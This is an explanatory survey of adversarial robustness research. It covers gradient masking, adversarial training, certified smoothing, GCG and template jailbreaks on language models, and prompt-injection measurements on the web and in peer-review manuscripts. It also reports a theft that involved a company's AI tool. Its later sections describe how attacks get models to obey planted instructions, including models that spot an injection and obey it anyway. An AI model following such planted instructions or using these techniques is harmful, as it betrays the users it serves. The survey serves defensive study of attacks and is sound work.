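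In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from papers just accepted at a leading machine learning conference. Seven worked mainly by denying the attacker a useful gradient, and adaptive attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh in part. Designers then began to test their own defences with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues picked thirteen defences whose designers had tried to do this and broke them all. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere found the same pattern in twelve defences for language models in October 2025.

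Researchers use the term gradient masking for defences that hide a model's gradients. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32 before the network sees it, to try to erase small changes. A value of 110 becomes 96, and so do 109 and 111. The gradient for that pixel is zero, so PGD has no direction to follow and fails. But if the attacker raises the pixel by 2, to 112, it rounds to 128, and the network's input changes by 32. Adversarial examples still exist, and some are now closer to the original image than before.

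An attacker can get round this by rounding the image when running the model but ignoring the rounding when computing the gradient. The rounded image is close to the original, so the gradient usually still gives a good enough direction. If the defence makes random changes instead, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws, a method called expectation over transformation.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also list checks for gradient masking. A one-step attack shouldn't beat one with many steps, and an attack without access to the model shouldn't beat one with full access. An attack that can change a picture without limit should always succeed, because it can turn the picture into one of something else. If a defended model fails one of these checks, the most likely explanation is that the attack isn't working properly.

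The published record may make defences look somewhat worse than they are. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, notes that an attack paper only has to break one version of one model, while a defence is expected to stop every attacker without making the model less useful. Zhang counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers among those cited in 16 reviews of AI security. The computer vision conference CVPR had 4.64 attack papers for every defence paper. Companies also have reasons to keep working defences secret. However, this doesn't excuse the defences that failed, because their designers had chosen the conditions under which they failed.

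### Adversarial training

The two defences in the 2018 test that did not hide the gradient were both forms of adversarial training. Ordinary training looks for parameters that give a low loss on the training examples. Adversarial training looks for parameters that give a low loss on the worst version of each example that the attacker could produce:

choose θ to minimise E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

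In practice, each training step first runs PGD against the current parameters to alter a batch of images, which approximates the maximum. It then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images, with their original labels. This changes the network slightly, so PGD has to start again for the next batch. According to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), the usual ten-step attack makes each training step take about nine times as much computation.

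A linear model shows how adversarial training affects the features a network uses. If an attacker can change each feature by up to ε, the worst change lowers the score by exactly ε × Σ|wᵢ|, so larger weights let the attacker lower it further. Suppose ε is 0.06, one feature averages +1 or −1 depending on the class, and another averages only +0.03 or −0.03. A weight of w on the weak feature adds 0.03w to a typical score but lets the attacker subtract 0.06w, so training pushes that weight towards zero. The same weight on the strong feature adds w and lets the attacker subtract only 0.06w, so the model keeps it. If the weak features carried useful information about unaltered inputs, the model loses that information.

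PGD only approximates the maximum, so adversarial training guarantees nothing, and a better attack could still succeed. But the measured robustness has held up fairly well. Bartoldson and colleagues note that models trained this way score only about 1 point higher against 40 steps of PGD than against AutoAttack. (For one of the defences that Croce and Hein tested, the choice of attack changed the result by almost 40 points.)

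A more basic limitation is that the defender has to specify in advance what the attacker can change. For photographs, this can be a change of up to 8 brightness levels, but nobody can list all the ways of rewording a request to a chatbot. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, compare the defence of language models to a game of "whack-a-mole", in which developers train against known attacks and attackers find new ones.

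### Randomised smoothing and its guarantee

Certified defences come with a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change the answer. The best-known method is randomised smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved a tight guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. It turns any classifier into a new one:

1. Make many copies of the input and add independent random noise, with standard deviation σ, to every pixel value of each copy.
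2. Classify each copy.
3. Return the most common label.

If the winning label has a probability p of more than ½ under the noise, then no change smaller than this ℓ2 radius can alter the answer:

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

As in the bound for spheres, Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies.

The proof works because the noise blurs the difference between the original input and the altered one. An attacker who moves the input a distance ‖δ‖ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by ‖δ‖/σ standard deviations. The worst possible boundary is flat and at right angles to this movement, and even then the winning label's probability falls only to

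Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )

This stays above ½ as long as ‖δ‖ is less than R.

If σ = 0.25, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and p = 99%, then Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is 0.58. An attacker's change of size 0.5 can lower the label's probability to 63%, but it remains the most likely label.

A guarantee with a radius of 0.58 holds when an attacker changes one pixel value by more than half its range, but it allows much smaller changes when the attacker alters every value. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the guarantee covers changing all of them by at most 0.58 / √3,072 each, or about 2.7 brightness levels, while the usual attack budget is 8. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the same radius covers less than half a brightness level per value.

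The defender has to estimate p from the copies. If all 1,000 copies get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 99.3%, which gives a radius of 0.62. If 100,000 copies all agree, the radius is 0.95. This extends the radius by about half but takes a hundred times as much computation, and the certificate still has a small chance of being wrong. More noise also extends the radius, but it makes the copies harder to classify. One remedy, which Zaremba and colleagues mention, is to clean each noisy copy with an image-generating model before classifying it.

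The certificate guarantees only that the label won't change. If the smoothed classifier confidently mistakes a truck for a ship, the method certifies "ship". The guarantee applies only to small ℓ2 changes made after the defender has finalised the classifier, so it doesn't cover a sticker, a rotated photograph or an instruction hidden in a document. Zhang notes that certified methods that give useful guarantees for small models often don't scale cleanly to larger ones.

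### The record, and what it costs in accuracy

The most robust CIFAR-10 model listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy at the usual budget of 8/255. It is a large WideResNet, the type of network that scores 0% under the same attack after ordinary training. Progress has been slow. A model from October 2020 had already reached 65.9% robust accuracy, and the newest CIFAR-10 models in the list date from 2024.

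Papers on robust models seldom report the accuracy an ordinary model would have had on unaltered images. Bunzel worked this out for 186 models from RobustBench. Each gap in the table is the robust models' average shortfall in accuracy on unaltered images, in percentage points.

| Images and budget | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap to the best ordinary model | Gap to an ordinary model of matching design |
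|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 12.01 | 7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 7.71 | 3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 29.47 | 17.47 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 17.88 | 8.52 |

(CIFAR-100 is a similar collection of small photographs with 100 categories.)

The gap shrinks when the designs match because most robust models use designs that were never the most accurate. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model gets 99.5% right, but an ordinary WideResNet gets only about 96%. Roughly 4 of the 12 points in the first row come from the choice of network, and the rest come from training. The matched figures are approximate because Bunzel could not find a published accuracy for 94 of the designs and used a related design's accuracy instead. With exact matches only, the matched gap falls to 13.96 points for CIFAR-100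 and rises slightly to 7.92 in the first row.

The matched comparison is better for judging adversarial training as a method. But a company choosing a classifier could buy the best ordinary one, so the larger gap shows what it would give up by choosing a robust model instead. The averages do include models from as far back as 2018. For the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models in the first row, the gap to the best ordinary model is 5.85 points.

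The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model misclassifies 0.5% of unaltered images and the most robust one 6.4%, about 13 times as many. If the ordinary model fails on every attacked image and all errors are equally harmful, the robust model does less harm overall only when more than about 7% of images come from attackers. If an error on an attacked image does 100 times as much harm as one on an unaltered image, that threshold drops to about 0.08%.

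### Can scale solve the image problem?

Scale has produced some of the best results. Zaremba and colleagues cite an ImageNet network with about a billion parameters, adversarially trained on about 5 billion examples. Its clean accuracy is 83.9%, higher than that of any ImageNet model in Bunzel's list, and its robust accuracy is 71% at ε = 4/255.

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how much further scale could go on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted the loss with a formula of this kind:

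L = A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that would remain however large they became, and it was lower when the synthetic images were more realistic.

The formula suggested that earlier networks were too large and had been trained on too few images. Bartoldson and colleagues used it to train a network with less than a third of the previous record holder's parameters. Training took the same amount of computation, and the network beat the record for robust accuracy by about a percentage point. A larger run reached 73.71%, 3 points above the old record.

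But the formula also predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfectly realistic images. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 leading chips. This estimate assumes today's training methods and is a very long extrapolation, since the largest run used between a hundred million and a billion times less computation. Still, it suggests that training the same kind of network for longer is unlikely to solve the problem on its own.

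To see what kind of errors would remain, the researchers looked at the 2,629 test images that their best model got wrong under attack. Three team members tried to classify the altered images and were right about 64% of the time on average. They did about 25 percentage points better on the unaltered versions. If people would get all the other images right, human accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

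The researchers judged 727 of the altered images invalid because the original label no longer fitted. The attack had made 39% of these look like something else. For example, most of the people confidently gave one picture of a horse the same wrong label as the network did. The other invalid images no longer showed anything clear. On images of only 32 by 32 pixels, the standard budget is sometimes large enough to change the right answer, although it is meant to be too small for that.

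Excluding the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy slightly, to 79.49%, compared with an estimated 96.46% for people. The human estimate is rough because it comes from three people who knew what the study was about. The comparison also favours people, because the attack searched for images that would fool the network, not a person. Even so, the network misclassified 1,902 images that still matched their labels, so most of its errors under attack are real.

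### Do larger language models resist better?

The same question is harder to answer for language models because attackers have many ways to change a text. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) made it manageable in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* by turning language models into classifiers, such as spam filters. They tested two model families, with sizes from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Their main attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds ten tokens to the end of a text and uses the gradient to choose better replacements, one token at a time.

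Size alone was not a reliable defence. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion parameters. On spam, a model with 50 times as many parameters as another was easier to fool.

Adversarial training worked much better. In each round, the researchers attacked the current model, added 200 of the altered texts to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of altered and ordinary texts. After five rounds, the attack's success rate on several tasks had fallen from over 90% to under 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds, although each round took more compute.

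The protection depended on where the attacker put the text. The models had been trained on attacks that put the ten tokens at the very end of the message. When the tokens went near the end instead, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones lost more of it. When the tokens went at the beginning, no model of any size resisted reliably.

To see which side gains when both use more computation, Howe and colleagues then measured how much the attacker needed to keep a 2% success rate against a given model as the defender did more adversarial training. When the defender doubled its computation, the attacker needed less than double its previous amount. This held at every model size they studied, but larger models shifted the balance towards the defender. If that trend continues, attacking a large enough model would take more computation than defending it.

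This comparison leaves out that the defender spends compute on training once, whereas the attacker in these tests spent it again on every message. Attacks could therefore still take a lot of compute in practice despite the attacker's advantage in the growth rates, at least until somebody finds ten tokens that work on many messages.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed the same data to ask how the cost of defence grows with the size of the model. The target was to bring GCG's success rate on the spam task down to 10%, with the attack's strength held fixed. Across eight sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, the computation needed grew as

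defence compute ∝ N^0.60

with a 95% interval for the exponent of 0.42 to 0.78. A model ten times as large therefore needed about four times as much defence. The cost of the original training grows in proportion to N in this family, so defence took a shrinking share of the total, from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. The exponents for three other tasks were lower still, between 0.35 and 0.49, although one of them was too uncertain for a verdict.

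This is good news for defenders, with a few reservations. The smallest models went through 60 rounds of training against attacks that slowly grew stronger, and the largest went through only 5, which probably made the small models appear to need more training than they do. For the four smallest sizes, which shared one recipe, the interval is too wide to support a conclusion. The result also depends on training against the right attack. When the models trained only on texts with random tokens added, none reached the target at any size, and GCG still succeeded at least 15% of the time.

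### What an attack costs

Ehghaghi and colleagues measured the computation that attacks on chatbots need in the same unit, arithmetic operations. They compared GCG with an attack that needs much less computation and puts the harmful request into a ready-made template, such as one asking the model to play a character with no rules. One step of GCG takes about 130 passes through the model to choose the next token, while a template takes a single attempt at an answer.

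To succeed on half of the requests, GCG needed 20 times as much computation against a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters as against one with half a billion. The template attack needed only 2.8 times as much. Within ten attempts, GCG's success rate fell from 99% on the smaller model to 73% on the larger one, and the template attack's fell from 99% to 94%.

The 20-fold rise is less impressive than it looks, because the larger model is about 15 times as big and each pass through it takes about 15 times as much compute. The attacker needed only slightly more passes. The total also includes the compute used by a separate model that judges each answer. That amount doesn't depend on the target, which helps explain why the total rose so little for the attack that needs less compute. These problems don't affect the success rates, which show that a larger model gave hardly any protection against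 the attack that anyone can carry out.

Safety training had mixed effects too. An attack that uses another language model to rewrite the request succeeded 98% of the time against one 4-billion-parameter model, but 75% of the time against a version with extra training against harmful requests. The extra training barely affected the template attack, and GCG's success rate rose from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest this is because the extra training used requests in natural language, which look nothing like GCG's strings of odd tokens.

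### More computation when answering

A developer can also use more computation each time the model answers. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they reply. Zaremba and colleagues tested whether longer reasoning made o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models from OpenAI, harder to manipulate. In one task, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage controlled by an attacker, who wanted it to answer 42. At any given attack strength, the success rate tended towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Instructions planted in web pages also failed almost completely in most settings once the model reasoned for long enough.

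The models had not been trained against these attacks, and longer reasoning improves ordinary answers too, whereas adversarial training usually makes them worse. Longer reasoning also helped against human attackers. Forty testers needed an average of 11.0 attempts to get a forbidden answer at the lowest level of reasoning and 22.6 at the highest, though the three levels in between were about the same.

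However, more reasoning gave little protection when the rules were ambiguous, because an attacker could rephrase a harmful request until answering it no longer clearly broke them. The researchers also found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less, which left it easier to fool. More reasoning helped only a little against altered photographs. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attack's success rate fell from 46% to 39% and then levelled off.

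McDonald and colleagues suspected that reasoning can't protect a model from an attack if the model doesn't see the image correctly. They compared three similar models that answer questions about images: one with no adversarial training, one with a little and one with a lot. The attacker used PGD to make each model give a chosen wrong answer. To increase computation, the researchers repeated up to five times an instruction to trust a written description over the image, a crude method that works on models that don't reason at length. With the largest budget, the repeated instruction raised the number of PGD steps needed from 6.2 to 7.4 for the ordinary model, and from 25.4 to 63.2 for the one with the most adversarial training.

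The pattern was similar but weaker when the models reasoned step by step about 200 photographs altered to fool other models. Accuracy rose by 6.5 points for the ordinary model and by 9.5 and 11 points for the other two. Only the last two gains were statistically significant, but with so few photographs the difference between 6.5 and 9.5 could easily be chance. The PGD results are stronger evidence that extra computation builds on robustness the model already has.

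Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that longer reasoning also helps open models. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of planted instructions when allowed 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% when allowed 16,000. The prompts told the models to ignore such instructions, and the planted text was the same for every model, so the results don't show how the models would do against an attacker who adapts.

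The benefit reverses if the attacker can read the reasoning. Suppose a chatbot has to keep a password secret, and each token of its reasoning has a 0.01% chance of revealing it. The chance of a leak is then 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. The tokens in real reasoning are not independent, but Wu and colleagues found the same tendency when they judged models by what appeared in the reasoning. As the reasoning grew longer, the share of planted instructions that one 14-billion-parameter model resisted fell from about 90% to below 20%. An attacker can use a password that appears only in the reasoning, but one who wants an email sent gains nothing from the reasoning alone unless the model can use other software while it reasons.

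Long reasoning is now standard in leading models, but it hasn't stopped determined attackers. The Claude models that Anthropic tested in 2026 all reasoned in writing before acting. The strongest automated attacker still succeeded in 91% of its coding attempts against one of them when that model had no extra safeguards.

### What a defence buys

Computer security experts rate a cipher by its work factor, the effort needed to break it, and Ehghaghi and colleagues recommend judging models the same way. A defence that sometimes fails can still be worth having if an attack costs more than it earns. For example, hiding a model's scores raised the cost of a typical targeted attack on one image from about $22 to about $6,500 at Clarifai's 2018 prices. That would deter an attacker who stood to gain $1,000 but not one who stood to gain $10,000. It also wouldn't deter someone who could use the same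 altered image 10,000 times, because each use would then cost 65 cents.

Adversarial training and longer reasoning also increase the effort an attack takes, by amounts that depend on the attack. What matters is the effort required by the easiest attack that works. A model that takes 20 times as much effort to attack with GCG is hardly safer if a template still succeeds 94% of the time.

Randomised smoothing provides a guarantee that holds against any future attack that stays within the certified radius. An attacker who can make larger changes can get around it, so the guarantee is most useful where something outside the model keeps changes small.

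Gradient masking stops only attackers who run standard software without checking why it failed, and it stops working as soon as someone publishes an adaptive attack. A buyer can't distinguish it from a real defence by the robust accuracy reported in the original paper. They need the results of an attack by someone who knew how the defence worked and was trying to break it.

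## How often do attacks happen outside the laboratory?

Criminals get past spam and phishing filters every day, mostly with tricks that require no knowledge of machine learning. Researchers who looked for criminals using gradients to craft attacks found none. The common claim that adversarial attacks are mostly demonstrations therefore applies to mathematical attacks, as far as anyone can tell, but not to evasion in general.

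Arguments about real-world attacks often mix up laboratory studies, researchers' tests on live products, and attacks by people with something to gain. A laboratory study shows only that an attack is possible. For instance, *Raze to the ground* (2023) describes an attack that rewrites a phishing page's code without changing how the page looks. The attack defeated the best research detectors of the time with just 30 queries.

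A test on a live product shows whether an attack works on something people use. Miao, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles*, ran such a test on the phishing detector in Google's Chrome browser, and the tests on commercial cars provide the same kind of evidence. But only attacks by people with a motive can show that a criminal would find an attack worth the trouble.

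### Spam, phishing, malware and fraud

Spammers have been adapting their messages to filters since the early 2000s, and large platforms now plan for this. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes how Facebook's spam detection has several layers, all of which a spammer has to get past. The first layers block attacks made at scale, such as sending many variants to see which get through. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. Facebook also delays its verdict, which makes it harder for a spammer to learn from each attempt. The company probably wouldn't have built all this if such attacks were rare.

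Phishing uses fake emails and web pages to trick people into revealing passwords or other secrets. Miao and colleagues cite an industry group's count of 1,270,883 phishing attacks in the third quarter of 2022, about 14,000 a day and a record at the time. The count doesn't show how many got past a filter.

In *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues (2025) studied only phishing emails that had evaded every security layer in place and that people at five companies then reported over ten months. Most belonged to small campaigns, which give automated systems little data to learn from. The study can't show how many emails got through in total, because it leaves out those that also fooled the recipient.

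Malware authors have disguised their programs from antivirus software for decades. It is less clear how they deal with detectors that use machine learning. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) used gradients to attack a detector in use, but acknowledges that a real attacker might instead try random changes and keep the ones that work best.

Fraudsters have a motive to fool payment checks, but there is little public information on how often they succeed. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance used AI systems to block 22.9 million scam and phishing attempts between early 2025 and early 2026, according to the OECD's *Binance's AI Systems Block Billions in Crypto Scams and Fraud* (2026). That number covers only the attempts Binance stopped, and it doesn't separate attempts to fool a model from attempts to fool a customer.

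### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Apruzzese and colleagues studied this question after a 2022 seminar at which people from industry said that "real attackers guess". They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of AI-related harm, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradients.

Apruzzese and colleagues then obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, which used deep learning. In July 2022 alone, 9,000 samples fell so close to the detector's decision boundary that experts had to check them by hand. The vast majority were web pages unlike anything in the training data. They looked closely at a few of the others and found tricks that had been known for decades.

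Such tricks can be very simple. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) explains that some commercial detectors check whether a page looks like a well-known brand's site. If a detector does this by comparing logos, it has nothing to compare when a phishing page has no logo.

However, the 9,000 samples could easily have missed a gradient attack, because they include only pages the detector was unsure about. A good attacker tries to make the detector confidently wrong, as Biggio and colleagues did with malicious PDF files, so a page made that way might never have reached the experts. Apruzzese and colleagues answer their own question with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

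Another reason to expect simple methods is the time and money an attack takes. In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector they couldn't inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of the subject. Researchers usually measure an attack's effort in queries, but a criminal might well prefer the method that took more queries and less time. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted people's time.

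*Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) points out that researchers usually attack a model on its own, while a real attacker has to get past the whole system around it. This makes real attacks harder than laboratory results suggest. But a real attacker often doesn't need to keep changes to the input imperceptible.

The evidence has not changed much since. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which covers network intrusion detection systems, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade one. Outsiders can't normally query these systems, and many of the features depend on one another, so an attacker can't freely change one at a time. The paper considers changes made without any knowledge of the model more practical.

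### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

Language models can be attacked with plain-language instructions, and some researchers have tried it. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that authors were hiding instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) examines 18 such manuscripts on the preprint server arXiv. Some of the hidden instructions were simply to write a positive review, while others set out a detailed framework for the evaluation.

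One defence of the practice was that the hidden text was a trap for reviewers who used AI against the rules. The paper rejects this because the instructions consistently favoured the authors. A trap only has to reveal AI use, for example by making the model include an odd phrase in the review, and doesn't need to make the review positive.

Authors who hid instructions in their submissions had a fair chance of having a language model read them. *When AI reviews science* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that language models had written or modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text of reviews at several major AI conferences. It also cites follow-up experiments in which hidden instructions raised the scores a model gave and changed the ranking of submissions.

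After the discovery, several of the preprints were due to be withdrawn. Elsevier banned AI from peer review, while Springer Nature allowed limited use if reviewers disclosed it. These facts don't show whether any of the 18 manuscripts got a better review. There may also have been more attempts than were discovered, because authors can include an instruction during review and delete it before making the paper public.

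### Prompt injection on the open web

The best measurement of prompt injection on the public web comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino, 2026). The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of an October 2025 snapshot of the public web, for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection. Many matches came from articles about prompt injection, so they checked the results and were left with 12,075 real instances on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

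The earlier example of a busy agent used an assumed rate of one injected page in 10,000, about 12 times this rate. But the measured rate is a minimum, because the search could miss instructions in other languages or unusual wording, pages behind a login, and sites that show the instruction only to AI agents. Agents also don't read pages at random. People might well send them to job listings or shopping sites, for example, where injections were more common.

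Most of the instructions were not attempts at theft, and some instructions had more than one aim. The table also includes instances found through two other search services, which bring the total to 15,387.

| Apparent aim | Instances | Hosts (roughly, websites) |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it write nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop it from reusing personal information or copyrighted text | 4,093 | 1,795 |
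| Make it reveal that it is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override its instructions, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract secrets | 13 | 10 |

Site operators had placed 81% of the instructions found in the snapshot of the public web on their own sites, so much of this activity is a dispute between publishers and the companies that collect their text. Of the instructions that promoted something, 48 recommended a job candidate, much like the hidden line in the CV.

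The planted instructions seldom worked. Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of them by asking 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them, presenting each page in four formats. The models followed the instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small models followed it 8% of the time when given the page as plain text, which removes the clues that the instruction was hidden. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection and then followed it. These results cover only summaries, so they don't show how often an agent with access to email or files would do something harmful.

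Google scanned the same public archive and reported similar findings in April 2026. It found mostly pranks, attempts to promote businesses and efforts to guide or deter AI agents. A few instructions were meant to steal data or delete files, but they were crude, and Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no count for that category, so the increase may be from a small base. Google expects more and better attacks, because AI systems are becoming more valuable targets and attackers are using AI to lower their costs.

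### The Binance theft

An AI tool played a part in a much costlier crime in October 2026, when thieves stole about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's incident report.

The attack began in June, when an engineer downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance detected the infection and replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were. In September they approached another engineer with a fake job offer and got him to download a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October they used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two more developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to empty the company's wallets. By 3 November, about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted.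 The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, considers the use of Binance's own AI tool the only new element of the Binance hack. The other steps were a poisoned software package, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and a permission that was too broad. "None of it required a model," he told The Jerusalem Post (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*). He also said the hack was the first large incident on the public record to raise the question of what hackers can do with a victim's AI tools.

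This may not have been an adversarial attack. The thieves already controlled an engineer's computer, so they may simply have given the tool orders as if they were that engineer. In that case, the model did what an apparently authorised user asked, and a model that resisted every prompt injection would have done the same. If they instead planted text that misled the tool, it was prompt injection. The accounts by Constantin and Segal fit either explanation. The theft shows that criminals will use a company's AI tools once they have broken in, but it is weak evidence that they fool models.

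### What incident databases can show

The best-known collection of attacks on AI systems is ATLAS, maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. It describes attackers' techniques and includes case studies. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world cases, mostly from ATLAS. Academics had carried out some of the attacks without malice, including some against live products. Other attacks would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted. ATLAS is therefore useful for learning which techniques can work on real systems, but the number of its case studies does not measure how often malicious attacks happen.

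The AI Incident Database covers harm from AI more widely, including accidents. Its entries can show that a kind of harm has happened, but the lack of an entry is only weak evidence that it hasn't. An attack gets into a public database only if somebody notices it, recognises it as an attack on a model and makes it public. A phishing email that gets past a filter is too ordinary to report, and a bank that discovers a weakness in its fraud checks has good reason to keep quiet. A victim who does report an attack may have seen only the altered input, which may not reveal whether the attacker found it by guessing or by computing a gradient.

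Demonstrations have the opposite bias, since researchers want people to hear about them and journalists like to cover them. The OECD's monitor builds its entries from news articles, with summaries written by AI. One entry, which gives Binance's figures on blocked scams, is about AI stopping fraud, so anyone counting attacks would have to read the entries first. If news coverage doubled, the number of entries could double even if the number of attacks stayed the same. No database supports an overall figure for how often attacks happen.

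### When are attacks common?

Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti (2024), in *Multi-SpacePhish*, point out that an attacker will try to evade a detector, whereas a cat will not try to fool a model. Attacks are common when somebody gains from a wrong answer, can easily keep trying and controls what the model receives. Spammers meet all three conditions because they profit if a message arrives, can send another version for almost nothing and write the message themselves. An author who hides a line in a manuscript is in a similar position, although the consequences of getting caught are worse.

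Someone who puts stickers on a stop sign has much less to gain. They control only part of what a car's camera sees, and they can't easily tell whether passing cars missed the sign. This may be why Apruzzese and colleagues could find no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples, even though the attack is famous among researchers.

A large enough prize can make demanding attempts worthwhile, as the five months of preparation at Binance show. Attackers also tend to choose the easiest way in, so a company may see few attacks on its model only because its staff or passwords are easier targets. If it fixes those weaknesses, attacks on the model may become more common.

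## What do attacks reveal about failures in rare events?

A successful attack proves that a deliberate search can find a wrong answer. It doesn't show how often the model will give that answer under ordinary conditions, and the rate could be a few per cent or practically zero. Attacks are more useful for revealing the kinds of situation that a model handles badly.

### From random noise to the nearest error

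The best evidence that attacks and natural errors are linked comes from random noise. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) measured how often a classifier fails when noise is added to an image, and used that rate to estimate how close the nearest error should be to the original image.

A linear classifier has a flat boundary, so its errors fill a half-space, meaning everything on the far side of the boundary. If noise with standard deviation σ in each pixel value causes errors at a rate μ, the distance to the nearest error is

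d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.33. Take a photograph with 150,528 pixel values between 0 and 1, and noise of 0.1 per value:

distance to the nearest error = 0.1 × 2.33 ≈ 0.23

typical length of the noise = 0.1 × √150,528 ≈ 39

The nearest error is about 170 times closer to the photograph than a typical noisy copy is, because most of the noise doesn't push the image towards the boundary.

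Deep networks aren't linear, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They found the noise level that caused 1% errors on each image, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. Most images came close to the prediction. In one example, noise of 0.08 made an ImageNet network label a panda "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The formula predicts an error at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. (An untargeted attack found a different wrong label at 0.024, so the formula is only a rough guide.)

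The two kinds of robustness also tended to improve together. Adversarial training reduced errors on noisy images, and training on such images made small attacks somewhat harder. Published defences that only hid the gradient didn't help with noise.

### Why the argument doesn't work in reverse

Ford and colleagues start from an observed error rate and predict a nearby error. Someone who has seen an attack succeed wants to go the other way, from a nearby error to an error rate. For a flat boundary, the formula can be rearranged:

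μ = Φ(−d / σ)

The table applies it to the same photograph, again with noise of 0.1 per value.

| Distance to the nearest error | Change per pixel value if spread evenly, in brightness levels out of 255 | Error rate in noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 0.15 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 1.0 | 0.66 | about 1 in 10²³ |

All three changes are too small to see, and an attacker with white-box access could probably find any of them. But in the last case, a system that classified a million noisy copies every second would take about four billion years to make its first error. So two models can look equally weak to an attacker but have very different error rates in noise.

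The main objection to treating attacks as evidence about rare events is that a search can find behaviour "too rare to ever come up in practice", as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write of language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They add that a search in the wrong place can miss failures that do matter.

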